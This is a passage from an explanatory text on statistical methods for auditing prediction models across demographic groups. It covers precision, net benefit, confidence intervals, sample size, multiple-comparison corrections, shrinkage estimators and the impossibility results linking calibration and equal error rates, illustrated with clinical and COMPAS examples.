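In preventive custody, by contrast, a false positive takes away the liberty of someone who would not have committed a crime. The false positive rate is the share of non-offenders whom the court would detain, and precision is the share of detained people who would have offended. Accuracy is a poor substitute for either. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that it treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal systems do. If a court considers one wrongful detention nine times as bad as one justified detention is good, the threshold formula gives 9/(9 + 1),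 or 90%.

High recall does not benefit the people flagged when a flag can send them to prison. The COVID-19 models from Indiana had their highest recall among Black patients, who were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. That pattern favours Black patients if a flag brings a hospital bed, but if it brought imprisonment, more Black people who are harmless would be locked up.

Many decisions can both help and harm. An investigation of possible child neglect can protect a child, but it can also put an innocent family through two months of questions, so an audit needs both recall and the false positive rate. False sepsis alarms mainly burden nurses. Roy and colleagues recommend comparing missed-case rates for sepsis at a fixed alarm rate, since any model can find more cases by raising more alarms.

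### Precision and F1 when base rates differ

Precision and the false positive rate can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two groups. If a model has the same recall and false positive rate in two groups of 1,000 people, but the event is ten times as common in one of them, its precision will be lower in the group where the event is rarer.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
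| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 120 | 12 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 60% | 11% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The model separates cases from non-cases equally well in both groups. Precision is lower in the second only because there are fewer cases to find and more people to flag by mistake. With a base rate of *p*,

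precision = recall × *p* / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

F1 includes precision, so it falls too. A useless model can even get a higher F1 than a good one. Flagging all 1,000 people in the higher-risk group would give an F1 of 0.33, while the real model's F1 in the lower-risk group is 0.18.

The difference in precision still matters to anyone acting on the flags. A harmless person has a 10% chance of being flagged in either group, but 89% of flagged people in the lower-risk group are harmless, compared with 40% in the other. The auditor can't conclude from this difference alone that the model has learned less about the lower-risk group. To test for that, the auditor can put each group's recall and false positive rate into the precision formula, using the same base rate for both groups. Any remaining difference in precision comes from the error rates.

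### The Brier score and its scaled version

Differences in base rates distort the Brier score in the other direction, making the lower-risk group look better served. A model that predicts the base rate *p* for everyone scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 where 20% have the event and 0.02 where 2% do. A good model for the higher-risk group might score 0.11, which is worse than the 0.02 the lower-risk group gets from a model that predicts the same risk for everyone.

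The usual correction divides by that baseline:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the group's own base rate. Zero now means no better than predicting the base rate for everyone, 1 means perfect, and a negative value means worse than the base rate. The useless model gets 0 and the good one 0.31. Scaling also makes the urban and rural difference easier to see, as Brier scores of 0.068 and 0.072 become 0.24 and 0.20.

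The scaled Brier score still depends on the base rate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's scores for cases and non-cases follow bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. Its AUC is then 0.86 in every group, but its scaled Brier score is about 0.32 where the base rate is 20% and only 0.10 where it is 2%, because few people in the second group have a high risk. The scaled score also combines ranking with calibration. A low value in one group is therefore a reason to look at that group's AUC and calibration plot, but can't replace them.

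Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score equals, apart from a constant, the average loss from a model's wrong decisions over every threshold from 0 to 1, weighted equally. This suits cases where nobody knows which threshold people will use. But a clinic that would never consider a threshold above 20% doesn't need to know how the model performs at 70%, so they propose a version that averages only over the plausible range. They recommend recall or precision among the people who get a place when the number of places is fixed, and the AUC when that number is still undecided.

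### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale by using the exchange rate that the threshold already implies. For *N* people and a threshold of *t*,

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight on each false positive is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, because a doctor who operates at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. ADNEX therefore has a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. The net benefit would be 0.43 if all 894 women had advanced surgery and 0 if none did.

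The model's advantage over operating on everyone is smaller than its AUC of 0.91 might suggest. It spares 296 women with benign tumours an operation but misses 20 cancers. If nine avoided operations are worth one treated cancer, the 296 are worth about 33, so the net gain is equivalent to 13 more treated cancers among 894 women. A model can add much more where treating everyone would be a bad policy. In *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, a study of a complication of aneurysm repair, the model's net benefit at a threshold of 20% was 6.7 per 100 patients, compared with −4.0 for treating everybody. Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve.

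Comparing net benefit between groups can mislead, because a group's net benefit cannot exceed its base rate. At a threshold of 20%, net benefit in the table of precision and F1 is 0.10 for the higher-risk group and −0.01 for the lower-risk group, where even a perfect model could not exceed 0.02. The negative value does reveal a fault, though. Everyone flagged has a predicted risk of at least 20%, yet only 11% of those flagged in the lower-risk group have the event, so their scores must be too high.

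When base rates are equal, net benefit can make a recall gap look less serious. At the 20% threshold, rural recall is about a third lower than urban recall, but net benefit is only 14% lower, at 31 per 1,000 rural patients against 36 per 1,000 urban patients. Because rural scores are low, 37 people miss help they needed and 108 avoid help they did not need. The 20% threshold treats four unnecessary offers of help as equal to one missed patient, so the 108 offset 27 of the 37. This is sensible only if that ratio suits the help being offered. If the help is a harmless phone call and places are plentiful, sparing 108 people a call is worth very little, and the threshold was too high.

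Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues adapt the measure for comparing groups:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + λ × net benefit

Here 1 − *p* is the share of the group that would stay healthy without the programme, and λ is the proportion of events the programme prevents among the people it reaches (0.58 in the diabetes example). With no programme, Asian participants score 9,380 per 10,000 and white participants 9,801. With the model that includes ethnicity, the scores are 9,435 and 9,808, so the gap shrinks from 421 to 373. Leaving out ethnicity would lower the Asian score by 32, more than half of its gain of 55.

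Most of the remaining gap comes from how common diabetes is, not from the model, so the change from before to after is more informative than the final figure. The measure also depends on λ, and an auditor who assumes that a programme works equally well in every group may miss part of the inequality. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues still recommend reporting the measure routinely.

Their second example is lung cancer screening. At the usual threshold of a 1.5% risk over six years, the models would select just under 5% of people. The researchers then limited scans to 3% of people and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. They compared the combinations in which neither group could gain without the other losing. The choice among these hardly changed the overall benefit, which varied by 0.8 per 10,000 people, but it mattered much more to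 the most deprived fifth, whose benefit varied by 4.2.

### The case against threshold-based measures

Some statisticians would give recall a much smaller role in an audit. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, leave it out of their four essentials, which are the AUC, calibration, clinical usefulness and score distributions. They object that recall, precision and F1 are "improper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones. Recalibrating the ADNEX model, for example, made its probabilities more accurate but its F1 worse. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, only F1 failed both of their tests, because it is improper and mixes statistical performance with the value of decisions without properly weighing the harms.

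Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, make a similar complaint about research on fairness. They found 62 fairness measures in 41 papers. Of these, 33 depended on a threshold, often one with no clinical basis, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. They recommend comparing AUCs between groups as long as calibration accompanies them, urge caution with differences in Brier score, and advise against comparing F1. They also advise against cross-group AUCs until researchers have tested them better. (Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.)

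The opposing argument is that a model affects patients only through the decisions made at its threshold. If a nurse calls 59% of the urban patients who need her and 40% of the rural ones, an audit that omits those figures leaves out what happened to those patients. A calibration plot would show that the rural scores are too low, but it can't show unequal recall in a model that is well calibrated.

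An auditor can satisfy both sides by reporting recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, together with each group's AUC, calibration plot, score distributions and net benefit. Impropriety is a strong objection to choosing between models by their recall, because a model that flags everyone has a recall of 100%, but it is a weaker objection to using recall to describe what an existing policy does to each group. Matos and colleagues themselves accept recall as a description if the threshold has a clinical basis and specificity is reported with it. Van Calster and colleagues allow recall and specificity as an addition to their four essentials. The auditor can leave out F1, because it adds nothing to precision and recall.

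Matos and colleagues would also check that a model performs acceptably in every group before asking whether it performs equally. A 0.10 gap in AUC is a different problem when the groups score 0.90 and 0.80 than when they score 0.70 and 0.60. Similarly, the gap in recall between urban and rural patients is about 15 points both under Youden's index and with 500 places, but the service finds nearly two thirds of the rural patients who need it under Youden's index and fewer than one in five with 500 places.

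## How many cases an audit needs, and how sure its numbers are

In the urban and rural example, the model flagged 80 of the 200 rural patients who later went into hospital, a recall of 40%. In another year, the same model might flag 72 or 88 out of 200 similar patients, so an audit should give a range with each figure. For recall, the width of that range depends on the number of true cases, because recall is calculated only from them. Adding 10,000 rural patients who stay out of hospital would not make the estimate of rural recall more certain.

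### The margin of error

The usual range is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The simplest version, for a recall of *r* among *n* true cases, is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that this formula is unreliable for small samples and for values near 0 or 100%. If a model finds all 19 cases in a group, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 19 patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval gives a more believable 83% to 100%. Its formula, with *z* = 1.96, is

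(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Cases found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 469 of 800 (urban) | 59% | 55% to 62% |
| 80 of 200 (rural) | 40% | 33% to 47% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

With only 20 cases, a measured recall of 40% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

The uncertainty of other measures depends on different counts of patients. The rural false positive rate of 4% is based on 1,800 non-cases, so its interval is only 3% to 5%. Rural precision is based on the 152 flagged patients, and its interval is 45% to 60%. The rural AUC of 0.856 uses both cases and non-cases, and its interval is about 0.83 to 0.88 by a standard formula that Whittle and colleagues give. A group's AUC can therefore look precise when its recall is still quite uncertain.

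For the gap itself, the auditor adds the two groups' squared standard errors:

gap ± 1.96 × √(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂)

The gap between urban and rural recall is 19 points, with an interval of 11 to 26. About four fifths of the squared error in this estimate comes from the rural group, which is smaller. Even an unlimited number of urban cases would narrow the interval only to 12 to 25, so an auditor with money for more data should spend it on rural cases.

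Checking whether two groups' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. Suppose a model finds 150 of 300 cases in one group and 180 of 300 in another. The intervals are 44% to 56% and 54% to 65%, which overlap, but the interval for the 10-point gap is 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. Requiring no overlap is too strict because it allows for both estimates being off by nearly their full margins of error in opposite directions, which rarely happens. Intervals that do not overlap are good evidence of a difference.

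### How many cases it takes to find a gap

Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how many cases would be enough. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equally large groups,

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. By this formula, telling a recall of 60% from one of 50% requires 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 cases in each group.

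| Recall in the two groups | Cases per group | People per group if 5% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 1,900 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 7,700 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 30,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Rare events require much more data. In the Massachusetts study that had almost no Black cases, suicide attempts followed 0.15% of visits. At that rate, finding 385 cases in each group would take more than 250,000 visits per group.

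An auditor may instead want a precise figure for each group. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which requires about 370 cases when recall is 60%. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a sample-size calculator, recommends the same maximum width for the AUC.

An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object that this ignores the model and the setting. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. Estimating its AUC precisely required 347 patients, including 149 cases, but estimating its calibration precisely required 949 patients, including 408 cases. They also simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients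 with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk still varied from about 60% to 100% between studies, so a calibration plot for a small subgroup can look alarming by chance alone.

Auditors often cannot get more data than they already have. The useful figure is then the smallest gap an audit of those data could reliably detect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. With 800 urban and 200 rural cases, that is 11 points. With a tenth as many cases, it is 34 points, and the audit would detect the real 19-point gap only about a third of the time.

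Combining attributes quickly leaves too few patients in each subgroup. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used a test set of 50,650 intensive-care admissions to look for subgroups in which two models had different AUCs. Of the 156 subgroups for which the calculation was possible, 36.5% had enough patients for this comparison. The share was 75% for subgroups defined by one attribute, 31% for combinations of two, and zero for combinations of three. These figures are for comparing models within a subgroup, but combining attributes also reduces the number of patients available for comparing one subgroup with another.

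### Bootstrap the person, not the record

The bootstrap is a general way to measure uncertainty, useful because no simple formula covers every measure or every kind of data. From a test set of 10,000 patients, the auditor draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gap. After repeating this at least 1,000 times, the auditor takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. The method works for F1, the Brier score and any difference between groups.

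If patients contribute several records each, the auditor must draw patients and keep each one's records together. Suppose the 200 rural cases came from 50 people with four nearly identical admissions each. Drawing individual records would give recall a margin of error of about 7 points, when the true margin is about 14. Zhang and Chu (2026) had planned to draw hospital stays in their audit of readmission predictions, *Same Model, Different People*, but drew patients instead because the 19,938 stays belonged to only 13,998 people.

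The bootstrap cannot make up for having very few cases in a group. If a group has one case and the model found it, every resample that includes that case gives a recall of 100%. Formulas that assume large samples also fail in small groups. Adu Bonsu's simulations with groups of 25 patients detected a difference between the models 61% of the time when there was none.

For AUCs, the standard choice is DeLong's test. It calculates, for each case, the share of non-cases with lower scores, and, for each non-case, the share of cases with higher scores. The average of either set is the AUC, and the spread within the two sets gives its variance:

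variance of AUC = (variance of the cases' shares / number of cases) + (variance of the non-cases' shares / number of non-cases)

To compare AUC between two groups of different people, the auditor divides the difference by the square root of the sum of the two AUCs' variances. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Comparing two models on the same patients, as Adu Bonsu does, also requires the covariance of their AUCs. Groups with equal AUCs can still differ in recall, so recall needs its own test.

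### Many comparisons

An audit of four attributes on five measures involves at least 20 comparisons. If there were no real gaps and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It is simple but requires more cases. With ten comparisons, telling a recall of 60% from one of 50% takes about 650 cases per group instead of 385. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps below 5%. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / *m*, and counts that gap and all those before it as significant. With p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, one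 gap is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Subgroups often overlap, as women and rural women do, so their results are related. Adu Bonsu accounted for this with the Romano–Wolf correction, using 2,000 bootstrap samples of patients to estimate how large the most extreme result would be by chance. This loses less statistical power than treating the 158 overlapping groups as independent.

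An auditor can make many comparisons without noticing. One who looks at recall in five racial groups and then tests only the highest against the lowest has in effect made ten comparisons. If the five groups were equally large and truly had the same recall, this test would give a false alarm nearly 30% of the time. Zhang and Chu included such a test in their study because auditors use it, and they point out that its p-values are too small.

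Rankings of the worst-served groups are especially doubtful. Adu Bonsu ranked subgroups by a "vulnerability index", which combines the difference between two models with the death rate, and compared this ranking with the size of the AUC differences in a separate set of patients. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

### KAISEN and the smallest detectable gap

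Roy and colleagues tested how gap size and sample size together determine what an audit reports. They ran their audit procedure, KAISEN, on synthetic patients, so they knew where they had created a disparity. They simulated 16 diseases, with three cohorts of 12,000 patients per disease, and gave every patient 15 social and demographic attributes. A hidden socioeconomic factor, whose average differed by race, influenced income, education, neighbourhood deprivation and insurance. The risk models did not use the 15 attributes. To create a disparity, the researchers raised some of the disadvantaged group's clinical inputs after setting the outcomes, which gave the model misleading information about that group.

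For each attribute, they found the largest gap between any two groups in either recall or the false positive rate. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among people with the same outcome to see how large a gap chance would produce, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Separately, they estimated the smallest detectable gap from the number of true cases in the attribute's smallest group. Seven of the 15 attributes show the pattern:

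| Attribute | Average largest gap | Cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 0.54 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Income | 0.51 | 12 | 0.52 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Rurality | 0.12 | 76 | 0.21 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
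| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant in fewer diseases. Race had five categories, the smallest with about nine cases, while food security had two large ones. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by the smallest detectable gap.

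Some of that improvement is built in, because any significance test compares a gap with its margin of error. The result is still a good reason not to read a list of p-values as a list of the worst disparities. The problem is clearer for combinations of attributes. The largest gap, 0.70, was for race combined with insurance, where the smallest group had about three cases and the smallest detectable gap was 1.02, which is more than the largest gap possible.

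Roy and colleagues call an attribute underpowered if its gap is smaller than the smallest detectable gap. By this definition, 12 of the 15 attributes are underpowered, but the threshold is too pessimistic, since seven of those 12 had a significant gap in every disease. The formula treats both groups in a comparison as if they were as small as the smallest group, and it doesn't account for gaps between two larger groups or in the false positive rate. An auditor can use it to judge which attributes have the weakest data, but should calculate power for the actual pair of groups.

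### "No significant difference" and equality

The age gap in KAISEN was not significant for any disease, but the data could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 33 points, so this result does not show that the models worked equally well at all ages. Small real audits have the same weakness. If the urban and rural audit had found 47 of 80 urban cases and 8 of 20 rural ones, the difference would not be significant, but its interval would run from −5 to 43 points, a range that includes both no gap and a severe one.

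Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, ran into this problem with a model that predicts hospital readmission among diabetes patients. They detected no variation in missed-case rates across groups defined by race, age and sex. But the intervals were very wide, and they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

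The auditor must decide how large a gap would matter before saying anything about equality. A 5-point shortfall in rural recall would mean missing ten more of the 200 patients. If the health service considers that unacceptable, the margin is 5 points, and the auditor should record it before seeing the results. Comparing the interval with this margin is more informative than a p-value.

| Data | Recall gap, 95% interval (points) | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
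|---|---|---|
| 800 urban and 200 rural cases | 11 to 26 | Large enough to matter |
| 80 urban and 20 rural cases | −5 to 43 | Inconclusive |
| 6,000 cases per group, recall of 60% and 58% | 0.2 to 3.8 | Real but too small to matter |

An equivalence test formally checks the last conclusion. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against that, whereas an ordinary test assumes that the groups are equal. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +5 points or more and one against a gap of −5 points or less, and declares equivalence only if both reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. In the last row of the table, the 90% interval is 0.5 to 3.5, so the groups pass.

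Showing that two groups have equal recall takes more data than finding a large gap. If recall were exactly 60% in both groups, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would need about 1,645 cases in each for 80% power, or roughly 33,000 people per group at a 5% base rate. Many audits of small groups will never have that many cases, and they should then report the result as inconclusive.

Judging whether a gap is within the margin requires its uncertainty as well as its point estimate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) compares a fixed limit on the gap in selection rates with a test that accounts for group size, using COMPAS and census records and 20 random divisions into training and test data. For one small group, the fixed limit would have signalled unfairness in roughly half of the divisions, while the test gave the same answer in all 20. A verdict that changes with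 the random split is unreliable, but a consistent one can still be wrong, since a test with very little data can repeatedly fail to detect a gap.

Even small technical changes can move an estimate across a fixed limit. Zhang and Chu used a language model to classify people as employed or not, and compared the shares of men and women it selected. The gap was 5.7 points with full-precision arithmetic, which failed their 5-point limit, and 4.2 points with a common lower-precision setup, which passed. The interval for the full-precision gap was 4.3 to 7.0, which includes the limit, so the true gap could have been on either side of it.

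### Borrowing information from related groups

Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 patients from the diabetes data. It included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Calculating recall from so few people is nearly pointless, but merging them into an "other" category would hide their results. Some statistical methods offer a compromise by also using data from related groups, such as older white women and younger Hispanic women.

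The simplest form is shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average:

new estimate = average + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (group's own estimate − average)

Here τ² is the variance of true recall between groups and σ² is the squared standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose average recall is 55% and true recall varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the model found 80 of 200 cases in a group, the adjustment raises that group's estimated recall from 40% to about 42%. If it found 8 of 20, the estimate rises from 40% to 48%. The second adjustment is right on average across many small groups, but if a particular group's true recall is 40%, the adjusted estimate understates its shortfall from the average by about half.

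Structured regression, the method Herlihy and colleagues propose, pulls each group's estimate toward the value predicted from the group's characteristics. It calculates recall, or any other measure, separately for each group, then fits a regression to those estimates with terms for race, age, sex, clinical features such as earlier hospital visits, and each combination of race, age and sex. A penalty shrinks the terms toward zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns the separate estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. The method sets the penalty between these extremes by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

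In their experiments, this method was much more accurate than separate estimates for groups of 25 patients or fewer, although simpler shrinkage did about as well. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower. The method assumes that related groups are similar enough for data on one to inform the estimate for another. It also assumes that a group's error variance is inversely proportional to its total size. This is a rough approximation for recall, because two groups of the same size can have very different numbers of cases.

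Miller and colleagues instead model how risk scores vary with outcome, group and other patient characteristics, for example as bell curves whose averages depend on age, sex and race. To get their "model-based metrics", they simulate many scores from the fitted curves and calculate the AUC, precision and false positive rate from the simulated data. One fitted model is enough to calculate every measure at every threshold, whereas structured regression needs a new fit for each.

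But this method makes a stronger assumption about the shape of the scores than the ordinary method does. In simulations where race and age affected scores in combination, a model that only added their separate effects estimated AUC less accurately than the ordinary method, even in some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the fitted curves predict scores left out of the fitting, and go back to the ordinary estimates if a simple smoothed histogram for each group predicts them better. Their intervals were slightly too narrow in their own tests, and Herlihy and colleagues found coverage well below the stated level.

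Borrowing information across groups also makes their estimates depend on each other, so the interval formula for the gap between two independent groups no longer applies. The auditor has to calculate the gap within each bootstrap sample and take the interval from those gaps. Shrinkage tends to make the gaps smaller, so an audit that uses these methods should print the raw counts, such as 8 of 20, beside the adjusted figures.

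## Explaining a gap before calling it unfair

In the urban and rural example, rural scores are 0.47 too low, and that alone causes the 19-point gap in recall. An auditor of a real model sees only the gap, which could have one or more of the causes below.

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The scores are too low for one group | Compare predicted with observed events in each group |
| The group has thinner records or weaker predictors | Compare AUCs and missing data, and see whether more data or extra measurements improve the ranking |
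| The group has a different case mix, meaning a different spread of true risk | Compare recall among people with similar risk factors |
| The records get the outcome wrong | Compare the recorded outcome with a measurement that does not depend on who sought care |
| The test data leave people out | Compare the people in the test data with everyone the model will score |

Petersen (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, advises first ruling out errors in the outcome and in patient selection, because either can create a false gap or hide a real one. Finding the cause of a gap that remains after those checks is harder. Petersen calls this the largest hole in the research and says that no method works across applications.

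Predictors can be weaker for one group for physical reasons. Abdominal ultrasound images are less clear in obese patients, for example, and hormone levels often predict outcomes better in women than in men. Developers can also cause the problem by training a model on too few people from a group, although this does not always do harm. A model trained on urban patients will work for rural ones too if illness appears the same way in everyone's records, but if it doesn't, ordinary training methods produce a model that fits the larger group better. One test is to retrain the model with more of the smaller group's data. If its performance improves, the training was at fault, and if not, the group may need better measurements.

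### A calibrated model with a large recall gap

Suppose a model's scores are exactly right for everyone in two groups. Group C has 1,000 people, 200 of them at 50% risk and 800 at 5%. Group D has 2,000 people, 100 of them at 50% risk and 1,900 at 5%. The model flags everyone at 50% risk.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among people at 50% risk | 100 | 50 |
| Cases among people at 5% risk | 40 | 95 |
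| Base rate | 14% | 7% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False omission rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 71% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 3% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Flagged people have the same chance of the event in both groups, and so do unflagged people. Yet the model flags 71% of the cases in C and 34% in D. Most of D's cases come from its 1,900 low-risk people, who each had a 1 in 20 chance of the event, and nothing in the records distinguishes the 95 who had it from the rest. The AUC also differs, because fewer people in D have records that indicate high risk.

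Raising D's recall to 71% would require flagging about 1,070 more people in D who have a 5% risk, and about 1,020 of them would not have the event. People in C with the same risk would still not be flagged.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this conflict is general. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. In the example, true cases have an average score of 37% in C and 21% in D.

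A short calculation shows why. If a model is calibrated, a group's scores add up to its number of cases. Let *p* be the base rate, *x* the average score of cases and *y* the average score of non-cases. Then

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

and rearranging gives

*y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the left side, and the base rates must be equal. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risk, including human judgement.

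Equal base rates make it possible for a model to meet all three conditions, but do not guarantee that it will. The urban and rural patients have the same base rate, yet the model does not meet all three.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a similar result for flags instead of scores. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

false positive rate = recall × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision

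At a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1, so the false positive rate is 71% × 0.14/0.86, or 12%, in C and 34% × 0.0725/0.9275, or 3%, in D. Equalized odds requires two groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. If the groups have the same precision but different base rates, a model cannot meet this requirement unless it makes no wrong flags or finds no cases.

Equal recall alone is still possible under the formula. A service could equalize recall without any gain for D by flagging only 97 of C's 200 people at 50% risk, chosen at random. This would cut C's recall to 34% and keep precision at 50%.

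Chouldechova applied the formula to COMPAS, the American reoffending score, using records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. In these records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed while precision was about the same for both races at cut-offs of 4 or more on the ten-point scale, the error rates had to differ. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to get a low score. Keeping precision equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would have raised the missed-case rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

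Given these results, a company cannot defend a score by promising to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Unequal error rates alone also do not show that the score is defective.

### Even the best possible model performs unequally

Even with enough data and a good enough algorithm, a model can perform unequally across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that cannot be improved. For each person, it predicts the true share of people with the same recorded information who have the event. Whether this model performs equally across groups depends on how the groups differ, and the paper describes four simple cases.

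| Name of the case | What differs between the groups | Example | The best model that does not use group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each risk factor is | One town has more old people, but age and illness carry the same risk everywhere | Calibrated in both groups, but recall usually differs |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same recorded factors | Two towns have identical records, but one has polluted air | Wrong probabilities in each group, and recall usually differs |
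| Label shift | How common the illness is, but not how it looks in the data | An infection is more common in one town but gives the same test results | Equal recall and false positive rate, but wrong probabilities in each group |
| Presentation shift | How the illness looks in the data, but not how common it is | Equally ill rural patients have fewer diagnoses on file | Wrong probabilities in each group, and recall usually differs |

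Groups C and D are a case of covariate shift if the same recorded factors account for each level of risk in both groups. The urban and rural example is a case of presentation shift. Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once.

Giving the model group membership as an input makes the best possible model calibrated in all four cases. But it removes the equal recall in the label-shift case, because the model then gives lower scores to people from the town where the infection is rarer. The best possible model doesn't guarantee equal average performance in any of the cases. Pfohl and colleagues therefore regard equal performance as an unreliable test of fairness, even when the data are plentiful and represent everyone properly.

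Their argument assumes that accurate prediction serves every group's interests, that help is not scarce and that the outcome records are right. Many services meet none of these conditions. The argument also concerns models that cannot be improved, but a model under audit probably can be.

### Comparing people with similar risk

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding weighted comparisons to the usual table of results by group. To compare group D with all 3,000 people in C and D, an auditor could weight each person by the share of people with the same score who belong to D. That share is a third among the 300 people at 50% risk and about 70% among the 2,700 at 5%. The weighted population then matches D, with the equivalent of 100 people at 50% and 1,900 at 5%. Weighting lowers the combined group's recall from 53% to 34%, the same as D's, so the different spread of scores accounts for the whole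 gap.

Weighting by the score, as here, tests whether the same score means the same risk in every group. The auditor can also weight by the model's inputs, which tests whether people with the same records have the same risk in every group, or by the outcome, which tests whether the model scores true cases similarly in every group.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps for a model predicting who earned over $50,000 than for one predicting who had public health insurance. Adding race to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, so people of different races with otherwise identical records must have had different chances of being enrolled.

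Weighted comparisons can also hide part of a model's error. If urban patients in the running example are weighted to have the same spread of scores as rural patients, urban recall falls from 59% to about 47%, compared with 40% for rural patients. The remaining 7-point gap correctly shows that a given score means a higher risk for rural patients than for urban ones. But because the weights are based on the faulty scores, the other 12 points seem to come from case mix, when in fact the entire gap comes from rural scores that are too low.

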